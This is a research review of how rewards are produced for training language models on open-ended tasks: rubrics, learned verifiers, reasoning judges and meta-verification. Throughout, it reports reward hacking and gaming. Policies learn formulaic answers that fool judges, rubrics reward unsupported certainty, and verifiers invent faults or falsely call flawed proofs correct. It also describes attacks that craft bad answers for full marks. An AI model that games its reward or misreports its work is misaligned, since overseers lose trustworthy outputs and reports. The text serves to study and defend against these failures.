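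Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. The rubric gave another 15 points for expressing no uncertainty. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36. The same could happen with the market memo if its rubric gives points for survey data on customer demand but the company has never run a survey.

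Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Claude Opus, given a written statement of what the evidence allowed, judged that the answer went beyond it. Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics were exploited, depending on which model had written them. On 45 harder tasks, asking models to write rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence reduced the share exploited from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the reduction for Sonnet was statistically significant.

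These rates depend on which model does the checking. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that judged the evidence, the exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The attacks also came from a model that could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find the weakness by trial and error. The 8% to 26% range therefore roughly indicates how often such rubrics reward unsupported claims on questions that have no honest answer of the kind requested.

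### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to stop a policy from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, they leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria but keep at least three. The same shortened rubric applies to all the answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. This requires no extra grading, because the judge grades every criterion anyway.

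Suppose two answers are each 4 points better than their group's average. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the single-criterion lead is always either 4 or 0, while the broad one usually falls between 1 and 3. The policy gets a steadier signal for broad improvement than for a gain on a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

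Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked on separate benchmarks by a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When training used every criterion, Claude's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Leaving out half the criteria, called dropout, raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

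With dropout, the best score during training hardly changed in medicine, at 31.5%, and rose by about 2 points in science. Scores still fell after the peak, and in science they fell by 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without it. A developer who checked regularly with a stronger judge and stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout, so dropout is more useful to someone who can't run those checks.

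Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so all three would be left out half the time. This further improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size.

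Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. The stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so these experiments don't show whether dropout prevents the loss of conciseness and accuracy that Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges graded without a rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding criteria missing from rubrics. For each rubric, a model writes a bad answer intended to get full marks. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would accept one that places Paris in Asia. If a verifier gives the bad answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model agrees that the valid criteria are intact.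 The process runs for up to seven rounds.

Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Repair hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer.

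Haocheng Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on the rubrics and scored each in five ways. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, usually by a small margin. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with directly written rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor.

The lead held up after adjusting for length and formatting, which suggests less padding. But nobody tracked a proxy reward against a reference reward during this training, so the evidence about reward hacking is indirect. The method also depends on a model to recognize defects, and Qin and colleagues' results show how much such judgments can vary. It would probably catch a claim that Paris is in Asia, but an invented customer survey would get past both the attack and the repair if the judge couldn't tell that it was invented.

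### Changing the rubric during training

RubricArmor finishes before training starts, so its attacks are based on another model's predictions of what the policy will do. Some developers instead revise the rubric as the policy changes, by comparing its current answers and writing criteria for the differences. This could catch habits that nobody foresaw, such as answers tripling in length. Mahmoud and colleagues list revising the rubric during training among the experiments that could test their explanation, along with adding criteria for specific faults, but they didn't run it.

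| Remedy | What it repairs | Measured effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on a few easily satisfied criteria | 2.0 points higher late in training in medicine, 7.0 in science (8-billion-parameter model) | Scores still decline, and missing criteria stay missing |
| RubricArmor | Missing or loosely worded criteria | 77.1% accuracy at picking the better answer, against 74.0% for the best rival | No direct test of reward hacking |
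| Revising rubrics during training | Criteria that no longer fit the policy's behavior | None of these experiments measured it | Whether the revisions keep pace with the policy |

The one related measurement is discouraging. Minglai Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that keeps the same criteria but changes their weights during training, giving more weight to those on which the policy's current answers differ most. Late in training, the medical score from the stronger judge was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% when the rubric was left unchanged. The researchers suspect that the criteria on which answers differ most are often the ones the policy is just learning to exploit. A method that writes new criteria from the same differences could have the same problem, particularly if the weak judge that missed the exploit also helps to write them.

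## Models trained to grade, and what happens when a policy is trained against them

A rubric misses whatever its writer didn't think of. A developer can instead train a model to grade whole answers without a list of criteria, but then has to find out by experiment what the model rewards.

### Four ways to produce a score

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked the better one. The usual objective, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, takes the probability that answer A is better than answer B to be

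1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the marked preferences as probable as possible. The pairs don't record why an answer won, which is one way a bias toward length can get in.

A generative verifier gives its verdict as a word. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes training a language model on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, each followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Two solutions that would both pass can therefore score 0.95 and 0.55, and so receive different rewards in GRPO. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to numerical grades, without training the verifier. If the model puts 60% probability on a grade of 7 and 40% on a grade of 8, the score is 7.4.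 This produced far fewer ties, and policies rewarded with these scores in robotics and mathematics learned from fewer attempts.

A reasoning judge writes out its thinking about an answer before grading it. Developers can train the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it reaches the verdict they already know to be right.

The remaining design uses the policy itself instead of a separate grader. The policy writes its reasoning, and its reward is the probability it then assigns to a stored reference answer.

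| Design | What it reads | What it outputs | What it learns from | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and answer | A number | Pairs with the better answer marked | No |
| Generative verifier | Prompt, answer and often a reference answer | Probability of "Yes" | Answers labeled correct or incorrect | Often |
| Reasoning judge | Prompt and one or two answers | Reasoning, then a score or a preference | Known scores or preferences | No |
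| Verifier-free method | Prompt, the policy's reasoning and a reference answer | Probability of the reference answer | Nothing, because there is no separate grader | Yes |

The last column shows which designs can grade the market memo. A developer could pay an expert to write a reference memo, but another good memo might make a different case or reach the opposite conclusion. Methods that score closeness to a reference answer therefore don't work for open questions of this kind, though they work for many questions that a simple program can't check.

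### Soft rewards across subjects

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Chinese college-level multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law, economics and psychology. They removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer, so the policy had to answer in its own words. Only about 45% of the questions had a single-term answer that rules could verify.

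Their verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and decides whether the two answers match. A binary reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A soft reward is the probability the verifier assigns to a match. Suppose the reference answer is "adverse selection" and the policy writes that the insurer attracts the riskiest customers. If the verifier assigns a 70% probability to a match, the soft reward is 0.7.

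Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from a Qwen model ten times its size. The graded answers came from a policy during reinforcement learning, so the training data included its messy formatting. They then used the verifier to train a policy with three algorithms. The table shows the policy's accuracy across subjects.

| Training algorithm | Rule-based binary reward | Learned verifier, binary | Learned verifier, soft |
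|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

The policy started at 15.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which supplied the verdicts, scored 22.6% on the same questions. The learned verifier beat the rules every time. Soft rewards helped with two of the algorithms and made no difference with the third. In mathematics, soft and binary rewards always gave results within a point of each other, perhaps because it's easy to tell whether two answers match and the verifier is nearly always certain.

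As the training set grew from 20,000 questions to 100,000, accuracy with the rule-based reward fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with the learned verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. These runs used binary rewards, so the improvement came from the verifier's better matching, not from soft scores.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test answers. It agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86, but it was the teacher model for the smaller verifier, and any bias it shares with that verifier would raise both the reward and the test score. The verifier's task is also much narrower than grading a memo. It doesn't have to determine whether the insurer's problem is adverse selection, because the reference answer already identifies the problem.

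### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, dispense with the verifier altogether. Their method, VeriFree, has three steps:

1. The policy reads a question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*.
2. A program puts the reference answer *y\** where the policy's own answer would go.
3. The policy computes how probable that answer is after its reasoning, and this probability is the reward, R = π(*y\** | *x*, *z*).

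Suppose the correct answer is 6, and a piece of reasoning leads the policy to answer 6 in 70% of attempts. A program that compares answers would give that reasoning a reward of 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same, but only if exactly one string counts as correct. VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples, so the training updates are less noisy.

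VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer, with more weight when the policy's reasoning makes that answer more probable. Zhou and colleagues describe reasoning that ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Two earlier methods would still train the policy to answer 6 at full weight, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this training little weight because 6 is improbable after that reasoning.

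The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

| Model size | Before training | Learned verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree did about as well as the learned verifier and needed no second model in memory. The test has an answer key, so these gains don't depend on a judge's opinion. In a separate run with all the mathematics removed from the training data, the model's mathematics scores still improved. This is some evidence that reasoning learned in one field carries over to another, although both fields had questions with definite answers.

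Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer answers are harder to score because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and the tenth, an unusual choice of word, has 0.01, the product is only 0.004. *RLPR* (2025) describes a method that averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 here, so one unexpected word lowers the score much less.

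Gupta and Joshi (2026) compare the two approaches to grading in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. On general questions, RLPR's probability-based score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier. But Gupta and Joshi also note that probability-based rewards still give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently.

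No part of the reward checks the reasoning, so if an invented statistic makes the reference answer more probable, the policy gets a higher reward for inventing it. This weakness seems less serious in mathematics, where false steps seldom lead reliably to the right number, than in a field where a made-up study can point to the right answer as well as a real one can.

### Judges that reason before they score

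Reasoning judges can grade without a reference answer, but training them requires examples with known verdicts. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) constructed such examples in *J1*. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a good solution with one that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, they had a model alter each request slightly and answer the altered version. They labeled that answer the worse of the pair because it responded to something the user hadn't asked.

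The judge reads the request and both responses, reasons about them, and picks the better one. It receives a reward of 1 if it picks the intended winner and 0 otherwise. During training it learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer, and recheck its assessment of each response.

Judges that compare two answers often change their verdict when the answers are swapped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on 44% of pairs in one set of questions with known answers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge on both orders, which lowered the figure to 37%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered it to 29%. They also trained a version that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. Order can't affect this version, but it gave both answers the same score on 9% of pairs.

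Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced one of the better judges of its time, but most of the gain was on questions with known answers. On one large benchmark, its accuracy on such questions rose from 65.7% to 72.9%, while its accuracy at predicting which answers people preferred rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved by about four points on both.

The training pairs may explain part of this. A judge that learns from altered requests is trained to detect off-target answers, but not to tell a sound market memo from an unsound one on the same subject, because nobody knew how to create those pairs with reliable labels.

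Developers already train policies with judges of this general type. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed one and takes off points for length. But Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 only on fixed sets of answers, so their results can't show what a policy would learn from it.

### Training policies against two kinds of judge

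Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues in their study of overoptimization, they treated one model's scores as correct. This gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning anyone can read. It gave each of about 164,000 answers a score from 0 to 9 for following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

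Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to reproduce the scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through GRPO with the reward

- −1 for an invalid score
- (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81 otherwise

where *s* is the gold-standard score and *ŝ* is the judge's. The number 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². If the gold-standard score is 7, a judge that says 5 earns 0.95 and one that says 0 earns 0.40. In practice this stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterward less than 1% were.

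On 738 test examples, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges showed similar agreement with the gold-standard scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

The researchers then used the judges to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, computed as Kwok and colleagues did. Throughout training, the gold-standard judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

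Most policies trained by non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose, peaked and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but no size of judge prevented it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original model.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly to a very high level. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had agreed with the gold standard slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, yet policies trained with it got far higher gold-standard scores.

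### What the judges had to learn

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out where the difference came from.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same size, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
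| 8 billion, imitated short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell after severe hacking |
| 8 billion, imitated medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8 billion, imitated long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising to a very high level |
| 4 billion, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising to a very high level |

Policies still learned to exploit the judge with rubrics, which had the highest agreement in the table. Judges that developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning, led to the same rise and fall as the non-reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, adding that imitation raised agreement by less than one point over reinforcement learning alone, but it reversed the outcome of policy training.

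The better judges also needed a lot of compute. The researchers used as many machines to run a reasoning judge as to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. They also tried judges that compare two answers at a time, and rewarded each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long. As with single scores, the reasoning judge led to a policy with high gold-standard scores, and the non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking.

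### The high scores were reward hacking too

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from a Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge and found that it no longer did what users asked. Every answer followed the same formula, which the judge overrated. The gold-standard judge overrated these answers too. The researchers had already written its instructions to guard against manipulation, and they rewrote them several more times to target this formula, but it kept giving the answers high scores.

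The formula also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policy trained on pairwise comparisons scored 90.8% there and 86.2% on difficult prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 could not follow difficult instructions as well as o3, so the benchmark had stopped measuring quality. The other two policies scored much lower on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model matters.

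Reasoning judges are much better as measured by the gold-standard score, but the Llama policy failed to give users what they asked for with both kinds of judge. The failure was harder to see with the reasoning judge. A developer watching the training reward and the gold-standard score would have seen both go up and had no reason to stop training.

It also suggests a less favorable explanation for the benefit of imitation. A judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy also exploits the original. Judges that learned to reason independently may have had different weaknesses, and exploiting those lowered the gold-standard score. Liu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. They emphasize that supervising a judge's reasoning in detail may be more valuable than supervising its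 final score, and both explanations could be true.

Gao and colleagues had thought their own policies were too weak for this kind of manipulation. Here, an 8-billion-parameter policy found a weakness in a judge about fifteen times its size. Keeping the gold-standard judge out of policy training did not protect it, because the judges that supplied the reward had learned from the gold-standard judge.

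### Why a fixed test set can't predict this

Suppose one judge passes 10% of bad memos at random, and another passes only the 1% that contain a certain stock phrase. On a fixed test set, the second judge wrongly accepts a tenth as many memos. In training, the first judge's errors favor no particular kind of memo, so they mostly slow learning down. The second judge rewards the policy whenever it uses the phrase, so the policy uses it more often and eventually every time. The second judge then passes 100% of bad memos instead of 1%, although the judge itself hasn't changed.

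Gupta and Joshi find this pattern across the studies they survey. For random errors, theory predicts that the training signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

With both error rates at 10%, J is 0.8 and the policy learns a little more slowly. If J is zero the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative it learns to favor wrong answers. Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, a Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, so the formula is incomplete.

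Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers made the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When another such flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. A policy also has to exploit a flaw by chance before training can reinforce the behavior, so a verifier that is safe with one policy may not be safe with another.

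Developers can still learn something from a judge's accuracy on fixed tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with a test accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it. Beyond that, accuracy predicted little. One verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge that used checklists did worse than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

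The answers also change as a policy improves. A verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. That comparison used separate models instead of one policy in training, but it shows that an old test result can become irrelevant as the answers change. Liu and colleagues' 738 test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data. Few of them, if any, probably followed the formula that the Llama policy later learned, so agreement on them couldn't be used to predict how the judges would treat it.

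Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a reference reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard score was supposed to serve as that reference, but people discovered the problem by reading a hundred answers, which takes far fewer resources than 120 hours on a cluster.

### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

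A developer who knows which bad answers a judge accepts can retrain it on them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges, including leading commercial models, sometimes accepted answers with no content, even when they had a reference answer to compare. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, and labeled these fragments incorrect. They then trained new judges on the fragments and the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had used to train their verifier.

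The new 7-billion-parameter judge almost never accepted the kinds of empty answers tested, although none of them had appeared in its training data. It was no worse at ordinary grading. Its agreement with people was 0.90 (Cohen's kappa), and its agreement with GPT-4o matched that of Su and colleagues' verifier. However, empty answers are an easy case, because anyone can generate thousands of them and label them all without reading them.

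Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the new judge. Gupta and Joshi describe another team that did, using retrained judges. Retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But when the team searched again, it found new content-free inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

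Liu and colleagues suggest similar retraining for the formulaic answers in their experiment, along with revised prompts and groups of judges, but they didn't try it. The labels would be harder to get than Zhao and colleagues' were, because someone first has to recognize that the answers are bad. The gold-standard judge, which had labeled everything else, gave these answers high scores.

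## Verifiers that invent faults, and how their reports are checked

A developer who rewards a judge only for reaching the right score gives it no incentive to make its written reasons true.

### The right score for a false reason

Suppose an expert gives a proof a zero because step 7 assumes the conclusion. A verifier misses this error but also gives the proof a zero, reporting that step 3 divides by zero when step 3 contains no division. The verifier still gets full reward because its score matches the expert's, and training makes it more likely to write similar reviews.

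Inventing a fault lowers a verifier's reward only when the proof is correct, because only then does it lead to the wrong score. If 80% of the training proofs deserve a zero, a verifier can be right 80% of the time by always claiming to have found a fatal error, whatever error it describes. The J1 judges' reward had the same gap, because they earned it for picking the intended winner, whether their reasons were good or bad.

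A false reason for a low score does no direct harm if the developer uses only the score. But a verifier that gives a flawed proof a low score without finding the flaw is probably responding to something else, such as careless writing, and a policy can learn to write carefully while keeping the flaw. A false reason also does harm if a person or a policy acts on it. For example, if the verifier blames step 3 when the flaw is in step 7, they may rewrite step 3 and leave step 7 unchanged.

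### Invented bugs in code reviews

OpenAI ran into this problem with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to review code. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their overall ratings, which accounted for missed bugs, invented bugs and nitpicks. It then used that reward model to train CriticGPT.

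CriticGPT caught many more of the added bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs and raised more nitpicks than they did. Training had made it do this less often than ordinary ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still called the rate "quite high".

A rater who knows about a planted bug can see at once whether a critique found it, but has to investigate every other complaint from scratch.

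Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both kinds. The team built a search procedure that lets a developer choose between longer and more accurate critiques, but did not know which balance would produce the best policy.

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that its trainers sometimes mislabeled answers after reading about invented bugs.

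The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so 6% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from real errors that the first rater missed, but some may come from errors that CriticGPT invented and the second rater believed.

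### Rewarding the review as well as the score

In CriticGPT's training, people judged whether the reported bugs were real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to make a similar judgment about reviews of mathematical proofs. The model checks whether the faults a review reports exist and justify the review's score, a task they call meta-verification. The training had five steps.

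1. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of about 17,500, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. Experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap.
2. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was R_format · R_score. R_format is 1 if the review has the required format and 0 otherwise. R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s′* is the verifier's.
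3. Experts read the verifier's reviews and scored them as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the experts' scores for the reviews.
5. The team trained the verifier again, with the meta-verifier's score as a third factor:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The reward is the product of these factors, so it is zero if any factor is zero. The next table shows how the meta-verifier's instructions apply to correctly formatted reviews of a proof that deserves a 0.

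| What the review reports | Score it gives | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The fatal error, but with too high a score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the third factor, a review with an invented error would have earned as much as one that found the real error.

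The meta-verifier gives full marks to the review that reports no errors, even though that review is wrong. Its instructions are to treat such a review as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors, because its job is only to check reported faults. In the table, R_score penalizes the mistake, but only because somebody has already scored the proof.

After the new training, the average quality of the verifier's reviews, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier had also supplied part of the training reward, so the rise is a gain in the proxy reward. Shao and colleagues do not report expert ratings of the reviews from before or after the training.

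The average also covers reviews that report no faults, which usually pass, so 0.96 is not the share of reported faults that are real. A verifier could raise its average by reporting fewer faults. It can't have stopped reporting faults in flawed proofs altogether, because its scores would have become less accurate. But it may have learned to report only the fault most likely to be real, since adding a doubtful one can only lower R_meta. It would then invent fewer faults but miss more real ones, which is the opposite end of CriticGPT's trade-off.

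### A policy that reviews its own proof

The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. At first, when the team asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_self)

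R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self equals R_score · R_meta, computed on the policy's review of its own proof, with the verifier's score used in place of an expert's.

| The proof | The verifier's score | The policy's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | No faults | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | Reports the flaw and gives itself 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | Claims the proof is correct | 0 |
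| Fatally flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | Claims the proof is correct | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed, but the verifier misses it | 1 | Reports the flaw and gives itself 0 | 0.76 |

A policy that can't solve a problem earns more reward by admitting it, which is an improvement on rewarding the proof alone. But if the verifier misses a flaw, admitting the flaw lowers the policy's reward by 0.24. The reward for honesty therefore depends on the verifier finding the same flaws the policy does.

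### Labels without experts

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed longer to find them. The team first helped them by supplying several reviews of each proof, and then automated the labeling:

1. The verifier reviews the proof many times.
2. Several meta-verification checks examine each review that reports a fault. The review counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
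3. If enough valid reviews agree on the lowest score that any review gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

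Repeating the review makes the verifier much more likely to catch a flaw it sometimes detects. If each review has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw and the reviews are independent, at least one of 64 will spot it 96% of the time. If the verifier never detects the flaw, all 64 reviews will miss it. The proof then gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept it.

For the hardest contest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reviews of each. It then revised the best proofs using reviews, most of which reported faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 of its reviews, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Experts graded the proofs that scored highest. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. Both results were at gold-medal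 level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

According to the researchers, the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and the system usually identified the real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete. These are good results for a system that had no answer key while solving. However, the researchers report no comparison run without meta-verification, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

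### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark, provides both a comparison of that kind and a better measure of how often a verifier's reasons are right. Kong, Wu and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. Experts read each proof in full, located its errors, and separated the fatal ones from those a small correction would fix.

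Models then judged each proof and explained their verdicts. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared these explanations with the experts' analysis, and its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. Its task was much easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because gpt-oss-120b could see the experts' list of errors.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for good reasons |
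|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. When only rejections with good reasons counted, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across all 11 models. Not all of the bad reasons were invented, since a review could also fail by reporting a trivial slip and missing the fatal error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score, 65.1 out of 100, which is the harmonic mean of the shares of valid and invalid proofs it handled correctly, with good reasons required. These were leading models in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

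GPT-5.5's false rejections also rarely came from invented errors. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or choices of notation as serious errors. Checking only whether a reported fault exists might let many of these complaints through, so the check also has to cover whether the fault matters.

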